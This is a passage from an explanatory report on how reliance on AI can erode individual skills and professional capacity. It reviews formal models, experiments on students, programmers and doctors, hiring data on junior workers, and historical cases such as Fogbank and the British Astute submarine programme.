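So better AI makes the loss of skill more likely and harder to notice. But the last column shows that better AI also reduces the harm from that loss while the AI is working. The harm is measured against a person who never used AI, whose error would eventually be zero. With an AI skill of 0.9, almost all the harm comes from times when the AI is unavailable.

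### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, have a similar model in which people also delegate because others do. They write H for human capability, D for delegation and K for the AI's capability:

H′ = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

D′ = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

The first equation again sets learning, at speed α, against forgetting, at speed β. In the second, people delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are (with strength γ) and when other people delegate (with strength δ). The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill relearn very slowly.

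Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with some random variation and an AI that failed 5% of the time. Human capability stayed above 0.80 as long as the AI's was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 when the AI's reached 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. They named the result after an ecological paradox in which a richer food supply can destabilise predator and prey populations.

Park and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.85, though it ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 under other settings. To see where real systems stood, they divided AI models' scores on four professional and academic tests by those of human experts. On this measure, AI had passed the 0.85 threshold by March 2023, when GPT-4 averaged 0.86, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. They accept that such tests may overstate what AI can do in real work, and describe the threshold as a hypothesis that follows from their model.

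They also claim that a society that delegated an ability for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it. That estimate depends heavily on ε, and raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 in their own sensitivity test cut the recovery time by almost two-thirds. Children start without adult skills, and schools teach them those skills within years. Very slow recovery is more plausible if the teachers and textbooks are gone too.

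### How well do the models fit real people?

Neither model has had a proper test. Huang and Vishnoi describe theirs as stylised, and their only worked example of fitting it uses made-up data. Park and colleagues used four published results, on students, doctors, GPS users and pilots. For each, they chose a forgetting rate that reproduced the one decline reported, so the model was bound to fit. For pilots, they also assumed that a 38% failure rate on a test meant the average pilot had lost 38% of their ability.

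Park and colleagues' larger test used maths scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three adjustable numbers, the model accounted for 95% of the variation. But they measured delegation by internet adoption and took it as given, so they tested only the equation for skill. They did not test the loop in which falling skill leads to more delegation, although the predicted collapse depends on it. Scores may also have fallen for other reasons, such as changes to what schools teach.

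Huang and Vishnoi's result that the person without AI always does better in the end depends on assuming that anyone who keeps practising approaches perfect skill. In chess, no amount of practice will make a person better than a good computer. If people's best performance is below the AI's, the person without AI may never do better, and lost skill may never show up in the results.

In the main model, people who delegate are also assumed to learn nothing from the AI's work and eventually forget everything. In one variant, people learn by studying what the AI produces. If this learning is half as strong as forgetting and the AI's skill is 0.5, people who delegate everything keep a skill of 0.17 instead of zero, which is still less than half the starting skill in the example.

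Both main models hold the AI's capability fixed, which is unrealistic. Huang and Vishnoi also tried a variant in which it improves. The boundary then falls over time, so a person who started on the safe side can end up on the other. The two outcomes also occurred when the researchers measured errors differently and when people misjudged the AI's skill. But in all these versions, people react only to current results. Someone who understood the long-term effect could decide to keep practising, and an employer could require it.

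### When does losing a skill matter?

Plenty of people have forgotten how to do long division and are no worse off. The same might be true of many skills people hand to AI, as long as the AI stays good and available.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm deciding how much human skill to keep. In the model, the value of that skill comes from the cases the AI can't handle. These cases become rarer as AI improves. In Huang and Vishnoi's terms, suppose someone has lost all their skill and delegates everything to an AI with a skill of 0.9. Their average error will still be lower than that of a person with a skill of 0.7 working alone, as long as the AI is unavailable for less than about 8% of tasks.

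An average like this can be misleading. The tasks that AI leaves to people may be the hardest and most dangerous, as Bainbridge found with industrial operators. Failures may also happen at the same time. If every hospital in a region uses the same system and it fails, they will all need skilled staff on the same day.

If an AI does a job better than a firm's workers, a firm that wants its workers to keep their skills has to accept worse results in the meantime. It has one reason to do so even if the AI rarely fails, because workers may leave a job that teaches them little for one that teaches them more.

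*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of a more serious problem, that people who stop doing a task may also lose the ability to judge whether the AI does it well. Huang and Vishnoi leave this out of their main model by assuming that a teacher or other evaluator measures every result correctly. If people have to judge the results themselves, and judge them less well as their skill falls, they may keep delegating to an AI that does worse than they think. In the variant of the model where people overestimate the AI, more of them end up with no skill.

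But skill doesn't guarantee good checking. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes research by Jussupow and colleagues in which wrong advice from an AI led to more wrong diagnoses than no advice did, among experienced radiologists as well as novice physicians, often because they monitored their own reasoning or the system poorly. People can also easily check some work that they couldn't do themselves. Anyone can see whether a repaired car starts, but a patient can't easily tell whether a scan shows a tumour. Losing skill is riskier when only someone who could have done the work can judge the result.

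Another reply is that delegation frees people to build more valuable skills. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, proposes judging a way of working by its immediate results plus the future value of the abilities it leaves people with. Someone who delegates may get less practice at doing a task but become better at supervising it. On this view, losing a skill is acceptable if what people gain is worth more.

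Park and colleagues tested a version of this argument by adding a second skill to their model. When people spent all the time they saved on a skill the AI lacked, their average capability ended up slightly higher than before. This assumes that people use the saved time to learn, when their employers may simply give them more work. When the AI became good at both skills, people lost both. That result follows largely from the assumption that people delegate whatever the AI does well, and it may not apply to supervision, which people can keep practising as long as they remain responsible for the outcomes.

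Heydari also points out that a common measure of AI's benefit, the gap between people's scores with and without it, can grow even as both scores fall. If scores with AI fall from 90 to 85 while scores without it fall from 80 to 70, the gap grows from 10 points to 15, and the AI appears more useful. Testing people without AI shows how much skill they have now. To find out how much they have lost by delegating, researchers also need to know how well they would have done if they had kept working without it.

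## How soon does loss of individual skill show?

Researchers have begun testing people without AI after they have used it, but a bad score can have three explanations. If a driver gets lost when her satnav fails, she may know the way but be flustered, and do fine tomorrow. She may never have learned the way because she has used the satnav since her first trip. Or she may have once known the way well and forgotten it.

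The flustered driver is an example of a withdrawal slump, the driver who never knew the way is an example of missed learning, and the one who forgot it is an example of deskilling. A withdrawal slump appears as soon as people lose the tool and should pass once they get used to managing without it. Missed learning can begin in the first session but stays hidden until someone tests the person without the tool. Deskilling affects only people who already had the skill, and usually takes months or years. Most of the AI experiments so far have measured only withdrawal slumps and missed learning, though news reports tend to call all three lost skill.

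### A quarter of an hour with an assistant

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 354 Americans 15 fraction problems. Some worked alone throughout. The others had GPT-5, preloaded with the solutions, in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning. On the last three problems, those who had used AI solved 57%, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. They also skipped more problems (20% compared with 11%).

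Part of that gap probably came from how the researchers chose whom to count. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, because people weak at fractions could get correct answers from the assistant. A second experiment, with 667 people, fixed the problem by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 76% against 89%.

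The effect therefore looks real, but much smaller for fractions than the first experiment suggested. Nobody would have noticed it while people still had the AI assistant, because they solved more of the earlier fraction problems than people without it.

This isn't deskilling, because adults don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. The people working alone had just practiced on a dozen problems, which may explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel like more effort. Participants had little reason to make that effort, because their pay was fixed and skipping carried no penalty. The researchers tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect would have lasted even a few hours.

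In the second experiment, how people used the assistant seemed to affect their later performance. Those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But people chose for themselves how to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The 37 who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had one. Ignoring the assistant could not have improved their skill with fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups' scores on the first test did not differ significantly.

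### Students who never learn the material

The best-known experiment on missed learning took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 students over four 90-minute maths sessions in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which the journal PNAS published in 2025. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without help. Some classes practised with their books and notes. Others had an open chatbot based on GPT-4, or a guided version that gave hints but not the answer.

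The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the guided tutor by 127%. In the exam, students who had used the open chatbot averaged roughly 27%, compared with 32% for those who had practised without AI, a relative difference of 17%. Students who had used the guided tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

The loss appeared within 90 minutes, but the practice scores suggested a gain. According to the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students with the open chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guided tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they had not.

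GPT-4 answered these problems correctly only about half the time, so its mistakes might have confused the students. To check, Bastani and colleagues matched each exam problem to the similar one that students had practised. When the chatbot made logical errors on a practice problem, its users' results on the matching exam problem showed no clear difference. The most common message to the open chatbot was "What is the answer?", which fits the simpler explanation that students copied answers and missed the practice. If so, a chatbot that is always right wouldn't remove the problem.

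Programmers learning something new show a similar pattern. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic. They gave 52 software engineers a coding task that required an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly at finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

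Although the engineers who used AI learned less, they were not significantly faster, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments. Those who asked questions and tried to understand the code tended to keep up with the group without AI, while those who handed the work to the AI did worse. As with the fractions, the engineers chose how to use the AI. The experiment does not show whether they lost any programming skill they already had.

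These experiments lasted hours at most. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in a county in central China, using 30 months of school records. Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. But their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%.

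Monthly exams showed the loss within half a year. Entrance exams, which test what students have learned over several years, took longer to show it. The full loss appeared only after about two years, when scores were 18% lower on the college entrance exam and 24% lower on the high school entrance exam. A teacher who looked at homework would have seen steady improvement the whole time.

The decline was concentrated among the 81% of AI users who finished homework unusually quickly and got high marks for it, which suggests they were copying. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI scored about as well on exams.

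These losses of 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations are enormous for education research, but averaging each student's scores across subjects makes them look about twice as large as they would in a single subject. Students reported when they had started using AI. The researchers compared those who had started with the roughly one-fifth who never did, assuming that both groups would otherwise have progressed alike. If students turned to AI because they were losing interest in school, some of the decline would have happened anyway. The two-year figures also depend on the few students who had started by mid-2023.

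The Chinese data show some sign of correction. The loss after five months of AI use fell from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025, even among early adopters alone. Students or their teachers seem to have been adapting, though most of the loss remained.

### When people keep what they learned from AI

The clearest contrary result comes from customer service. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 support agents at a company where an AI assistant suggested replies during live conversations. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. During outages, agents who had been using the assistant kept some of their gains. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the best ones.

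Tsipursky suggests that the difference comes from how people use the AI's advice. A support agent reads a suggestion, adapts it, sees how the customer reacts and then handles another case. A student who copies a solution gets none of that practice or feedback. The tasks also differ in what there is to learn. A good phrase for calming an angry customer works again on the next call, but the answer to one maths problem doesn't solve another. The study tested neither explanation, and outages are a weaker test than randomly removing the assistant.

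Students can gain from AI too. Contractor and Reyes, in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), randomly gave some of 211 students an AI assistant during a study session and then tested everyone without it. The AI group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules on the first test, so some of the initial gain may not be learning. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, the gains went mainly to students who asked for explanations. Those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

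In several of these studies, people who asked AI to explain did better than people who asked it to do the work. But in nearly all of them, people chose how to use the AI, and keen learners may prefer explanations. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, has a similar limitation. People who asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked, but those who asked may already have been finding the puzzles harder.

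Bastani and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a tool's design matters, because they assigned the type of help at random. However, the guided tutor had two advantages over the open chatbot, since it withheld answers and had the correct solution to work from. The tutor also only prevented a loss, as students who used it did far better in practice than students with a textbook but no better in the exam.

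Longer-term records of programmers are consistent with the idea that AI affects different learners differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users who had made the rosters for major contests where people compete without AI. Those contests may motivate people to use AI in ways that build skill, or they may just select the people who used it that way.

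### Experienced doctors and a detection tool

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing that AI can reduce a skill people already have. The study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had about 28 years' experience on average. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

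In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months or so after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The researchers left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the new system, and the drop remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

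The rate was 25.3% on days when the AI was on and 22.4% on other days, so a hospital that compared the two would have concluded that the AI was helping. Only the figures from before the AI arrived suggest that the doctors had got worse. Budzyń and colleagues note that some trials of AI in colonoscopy may have overstated its benefits by comparing it with doctors who had already come to rely on it.

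Other changes could explain some or all of the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), warned that this extra workload might be responsible. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those earlier rates had been high by chance.

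The doctors seem unlikely to have lost skill through lack of practice, because they still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI. They may instead have become less attentive on days without it, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect. That would be closer to a withdrawal slump that returns whenever the AI is off.

Two later studies support this reading, or at least don't show lasting harm. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used an AI detector, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

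| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the AI is removed. But the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so perhaps they never relied on it. Because there were only six of them, the results are also compatible with a fall to about 23%.

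*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years. Half its examination rooms had AI, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, and also found more of the larger adenomas there. The letter suggests this is because AI draws doctors' attention to small, harmless growths. If that is right, the harm occurs while the tool is on, and the usual detection rate does not show it.

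AI may also help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors trained with AI detection went on to do better on quality measures than those trained without it. But the study included only six doctors.

If doctors do get worse, patients may not feel the effects for years, because an adenoma usually takes a long time to become cancer. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so most of the extra misses may have been less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the study could easily have missed a small change.

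### Which skills fade without practice

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues combined 53 studies of skill decay in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998). They found almost no loss of skill immediately after training, but a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. At that point, the average person would do worse than about 92% of people had done at the end of training. Skill declined less on physical tasks and tasks that depend on speed than on mental tasks and tasks that depend on accuracy.

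Much of the work that people now give to AI is mental and has to be accurate, so on this evidence their skill at it may fade fairly fast. But these figures come from people who had stopped practising completely, often soon after learning the skill. Someone with 20 years' experience who still does a third of the work alone should lose far less.

Long experience protects some skills better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the plane by hand was mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument.

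Manual flying skills do fade. In 2016 Haslbeck and Hoermann reported that short-haul pilots, who take off and land much more often, generally flew a manual landing approach more accurately than long-haul pilots. This partly supports Bainbridge's expectation that fine control would fade without use, but in Casner's simulator, pilots' mental skills had declined more. A check that tested only how smoothly pilots handled the controls would have missed most of the problem. Concerned about skill loss, American regulators advised airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand.

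Some knowledge lasts for decades. In 1984 the psychologist Harry Bahrick tested people who had studied Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier and had hardly used it since. Their knowledge fell for three to six years and then stayed roughly level for about 25 more. People who had learned more Spanish kept more. Missed learning is therefore a greater concern than deskilling in one respect, because someone who never learned a skill properly has no retained knowledge to use.

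The clearest case of deskilling by software is a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, described by Lenharo, of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Nobody had tested their skills while the system worked, because there was no reason to, so they could have lost them in the second year or the ninth.

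### How long each effect took to appear

In the table, "test" means a test without the tool. The times show when researchers looked, which may be long after an effect began.

| Study | Time with the tool | When the test came | Result | Visible with the tool on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | About 15 minutes | Immediately | 71% solved, against 77% | No, people with AI solved more |
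| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | Part of a 90-minute session, four times | Same session | Exam scores 17% lower | No, practice scores rose 48% |
| Shen and Tamkin | One coding task | Immediately | 50% in a quiz, against 67% | Not from the finished code |
| Contractor and Reyes | One study session | Same session and a week later | Higher scores, less so after a week | No loss found |
| Strömberg and colleagues, monthly exams | 6 months | Every month | Scores 20% lower | No, homework scores rose 18% |
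| Strömberg and colleagues, entrance exams | 2 years | At the end of a school stage | Scores 18% and 24% lower | No, homework scores rose |
| Budzyń and colleagues | About 3 months | On days without AI | Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Barely, the rate with AI was 25.3% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 69 to 312 colonoscopies per doctor | After the AI was gone | No clear change | No loss found |
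| Okumura and colleagues | Up to 3 years | Throughout, in rooms without AI | No decline | No loss found |
| Customer service agents | Varied | During outages | Some gains kept | No loss found |
| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | More than 10 years | When the system went away | Several routine tasks forgotten | No |

Missed learning can show within an hour if someone tests for it, but otherwise may not show until a final exam or a first job. There is too little evidence to give a typical lag for deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, the Polish one, and the drop reported in that study may not have been deskilling.

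None of these studies followed experienced workers for years after they handed most of a task to AI, tested them regularly without it, and compared them with similar workers who kept doing the task themselves. The three-year study in Japan comes closest, but its AI only highlighted areas on the screen while the doctor did the examination. A programmer who lets an AI agent write nearly all the code gives up far more practice than those doctors did. No one has tracked people who learned their job with such an agent from the first day, or measured how long experts need to regain a skill they lost through delegation.

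## How long does it take a profession to notice and rebuild lost capacity?

A profession can lose capacity even if none of its members forgets anything. Experts retire, and their number falls if too few people have trained to replace them. AI could cause this by doing the routine work that employers used to give to beginners. Testing existing workers' skills would not reveal the loss, because it would miss the people who never joined the profession.

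### A pipeline with a ten-year delay

Suppose a profession has 100 senior experts, training takes ten years and a senior career lasts 25. The number of experts stays steady if four people start training, four qualify and four retire each year. Then employers halve the intake to two a year, perhaps because AI does the trainees' work more cheaply.

For ten years the number of seniors doesn't change, because people who started before the cut are still qualifying. After that, only two qualify each year while four retire. Suppose the profession notices the shortage in year 15, when it has 90 seniors, and restores the intake at once:

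| Year | Start training each year from now on | Qualify each year from now on | Retire each year from now on | Senior experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 15 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 90 |
| 25 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 70 |
| 35 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 70 |
| 50 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100 |

The number of experts keeps falling for another ten years, to 70, because everyone who qualifies in that time started under the lower intake. It then stays at 70 for ten years because new experts only replace those retiring from the larger groups that qualified before the cut. Recovery begins in year 35, when the smaller groups start to retire, and finishes in year 50. At its worst, the shortage is three times as large as when the profession noticed it.

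People managing a stock tend to neglect its supply line, which in this profession is the trainees. Their number falls from 40 to 38 in the first year and to 20 by the tenth, so anyone who counted them could foresee the shortage. If the profession had restored the intake in year 5, it would never have had fewer than 90 seniors.

Trying to catch up can cause an overshoot. Suppose that from year 15 the profession takes in six trainees a year for 15 years, to replace all 30 people it failed to train. It gets back to 100 seniors in year 38, but the number keeps rising to 130 in year 50, because the extra seniors arrive when unusually few people are retiring. There would also be a shortage of teachers, because by year 25 each senior would supervise more than twice as many trainees as before the cut.

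Real professions have more room to adjust because they can recruit from abroad or persuade people to retire later. But they may also need more experts each year, in which case restoring the old intake would leave them short.

### Are employers hiring fewer beginners?

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most detailed American evidence. They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed group of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They also ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect.

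Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. In July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. In the same exposed occupations, employment of 35- to 49-year-olds grew by about 10%. Economists call a change seniority-biased when it favours senior workers over junior ones.

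The gap came from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. Young people already in those occupations did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that studies by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger and by Tucker also found fewer people entering junior roles. Hyman and colleagues, however, found some signs of higher layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California.

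Total employment hides most of this, much as the number of seniors does in the pipeline example. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% in the whole sample.

A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and the organisation RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 rate, a shortfall of about 4% (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). It attributed the gap to people "not being hired in the first place" rather than to layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed.

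The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued, and it covers workers of all ages. Job-posting figures are more directly relevant to training, but they show a much smaller change. They could also understate the problem if entry-level jobs become harder to get. *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an analysis by the consultancy PwC in which employers were asking for more in these roles than most beginners can offer.

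### Is AI the cause?

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have led employers to hire fewer beginners even without AI, and the Burning Glass report names both as possible causes.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect employment overall, but argue that they don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Their payroll data support this. Among firms with records going back to 2018, young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the figure at 18. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

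Education is harder to rule out. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrank the gap from 18 points to 9. Also adjusting for interest rates and working from home reduced it to 8 points, a gap that could have been due to chance. Young graduates may be having trouble finding work for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the formal knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of AI's effect.

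The timing is also ambiguous. Exposed occupations did better than others early in the pandemic but had lost that advantage by ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so part of their decline came before it. They later fell below their pre-pandemic position. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, perhaps because ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

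The best evidence that AI has contributed to the fall in young people's employment comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them from those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Young people's employment fell in the first group and showed no similar decline in the second. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. However, the researchers call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

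Economists noticed the fall in junior employment within three years of ChatGPT's release, though they haven't agreed on the cause. The cause matters for predicting whether hiring will recover, but the missing beginners reduce the future supply of experts either way. In the example profession, a 19% cut in intake would eventually reduce the number of seniors from 100 to 97 if it lasted four years, and to 81 if it never ended. In both cases the number would stay at 100 for the first ten years. So the damage so far may be small.

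### Two capacities that governments lost and rebuilt

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it in about 1989 and later dismantled the factory, apart from a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish one type and needed more Fogbank. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the agency had few records of how to make it, and almost everyone who knew had retired or left.

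The NNSA briefly considered a substitute for Fogbank, but was confident that it could make the material because it had done so before. In its review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

The agency planned to open a new factory in March 2005 and spend two years relearning the process. The factory opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was ready a year later. The Fogbank problems cost an extra $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready in the meantime. The $92 million total sometimes cited seems to count the $23 million twice.

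Better records would not have solved everything. Investigators at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory eventually traced the problem to an impurity that the original process had left in the material. A later step depended on it, but nobody had written this down or tested for the impurity. The new team's product was worse because they purified the ingredients more thoroughly.

Lost knowledge was only part of the problem. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, argued that poor planning and management contributed at least as much. The GAO also noted that the factory's one-year delay almost exactly matched the warhead's. But the agency responsible for the warhead would not have had to set aside two years for relearning if it had kept the skill.

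Britain had a similar experience with submarines. It designed its Vanguard class in the 1980s and did not order the next nuclear-powered class, the Astute, until 1997, by which time much of the design workforce had dispersed. Schank, Lacroix and colleagues reviewed the programme for the Ministry of Defence in *Learning from Experience*, a study by the research organisation RAND. According to RAND's summary, the ministry and industry had both greatly underestimated the effect of the gap.

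The problems became clear only after design work was well under way. In 2003 the ministry renegotiated the contract, and the builder got help from experienced designers at Electric Boat, an American submarine yard. By late 2009 the programme was 57 months behind schedule and £1.35 billion over budget, according to official figures. The first Astute submarine entered service in 2010. Lost skill accounts for only part of the overrun, because new design software and a new division of responsibility between the ministry and its contractor also caused trouble.

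| | Fogbank | British submarine design |
|---|---|---|
| Regular work stopped | About 1989 | Late 1980s or early 1990s |
| Loss became clear | 2000 | By 2003 |
| First finished product | 2008 | 2010 |
| Time to notice | About 11 years | More than 10 years |
| Time to recover | About 8 years | About 7 years |
| Extra cost | $69 million | £1.35 billion, from all causes |

In both cases, people discovered the loss when they next needed the capacity. Hospitals would notice a shortage of surgeons much sooner, because they need surgeons every day. But if AI took over most of the daily work in a profession, the human experts might become more like the Fogbank team, whose absence didn't matter until a particular job came up.

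Both recoveries were also much quicker than the one in the pipeline example, which took 35 years after intake was restored. Each needed a fairly small team and had something left to build on. The NNSA still had its pilot plant, and Britain could borrow designers from an ally. If a profession shrank in every country at once, no country would have spare experts to lend.

Britain later slowed the building of its Astute submarines, partly to avoid another gap in work before the next class was ready and partly to save money in the short term. This added £200 million to the cost and delayed the boats by an average of 28 months, according to *The Major Projects Report 2011* by the National Audit Office (NAO), Britain's public spending auditor. Even so, the NAO's *The Defence Nuclear Enterprise* found that some risks the office had raised ten years earlier, including risks over skills, remained.

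The US Navy anticipated a gap in submarine design and asked RAND what it would cost to let the skills fade. RAND's *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007) recommended that the navy consider starting the next design early and spreading the work over a longer period.

### Could AI make the loss easier to repair, or harmless?

AI might shorten training. Suppose that in year 15 of the pipeline example, when the profession restores its intake, AI also cuts training for new entrants from ten years to five. The number of seniors then falls to 80 instead of 70 and returns to 100 by year 40 instead of year 50. Recovery is still slow because the people who never trained would each have worked for 25 years.

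To find out whether AI shortens training, researchers could randomly assign trainees to learn with or without it and measure how long each group takes to reach the same standard unaided. The test should include rare and difficult cases, where a profession is most likely to need its own experts. Most experiments so far have followed learners for only hours or weeks, and their results are mixed.

AI might also make the lost capacity unnecessary, as new technology nearly did with Fogbank. In 2000, computer simulations weren't good enough to show that a substitute would work in the warhead. By 2007 they had improved enough for the NNSA to develop one while it kept working on Fogbank. It planned to certify the substitute as a backup by the end of 2009.

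A profession that wanted similar proof could record how often human experts have to correct or take over from AI, and how serious those cases are. If such cases became very rare over several years, and the AI also coped with unfamiliar problems and equipment failures, the profession could safely train fewer people. It would also need a way to check the AI's work that did not depend on the experts it planned to do without.

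Hiring patterns don't yet suggest that experienced people are unnecessary. If they were, employers should be cutting senior jobs as well as junior ones in occupations exposed to AI, but employment of 35- to 49-year-olds there has grown. But hiring only shows what employers want now. Someone who starts ten years of training in 2026 would work as a senior expert from 2036 to 2061, and AI may be able to do far more by then.

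Training too many people also does harm, and much of it would fall on those who spent ten years preparing for jobs that no longer existed. But surplus experts can retrain or move to related work, while a profession with too few may have to wait ten years for more to qualify.

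## Would waiting for visible harm work for dependence on AI?

Here, people depend on AI when they can no longer do or check something important without it. A profession that relies on AI and trains too few beginners may not run short of experts for ten years, and other kinds of dependence could stay hidden for just as long. Waiting for visible harm would work only if societies could then correct it faster than it grew.

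### The case for gradual correction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that societies will have time to adapt. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. Applied to dependence on AI, their argument goes roughly like this:

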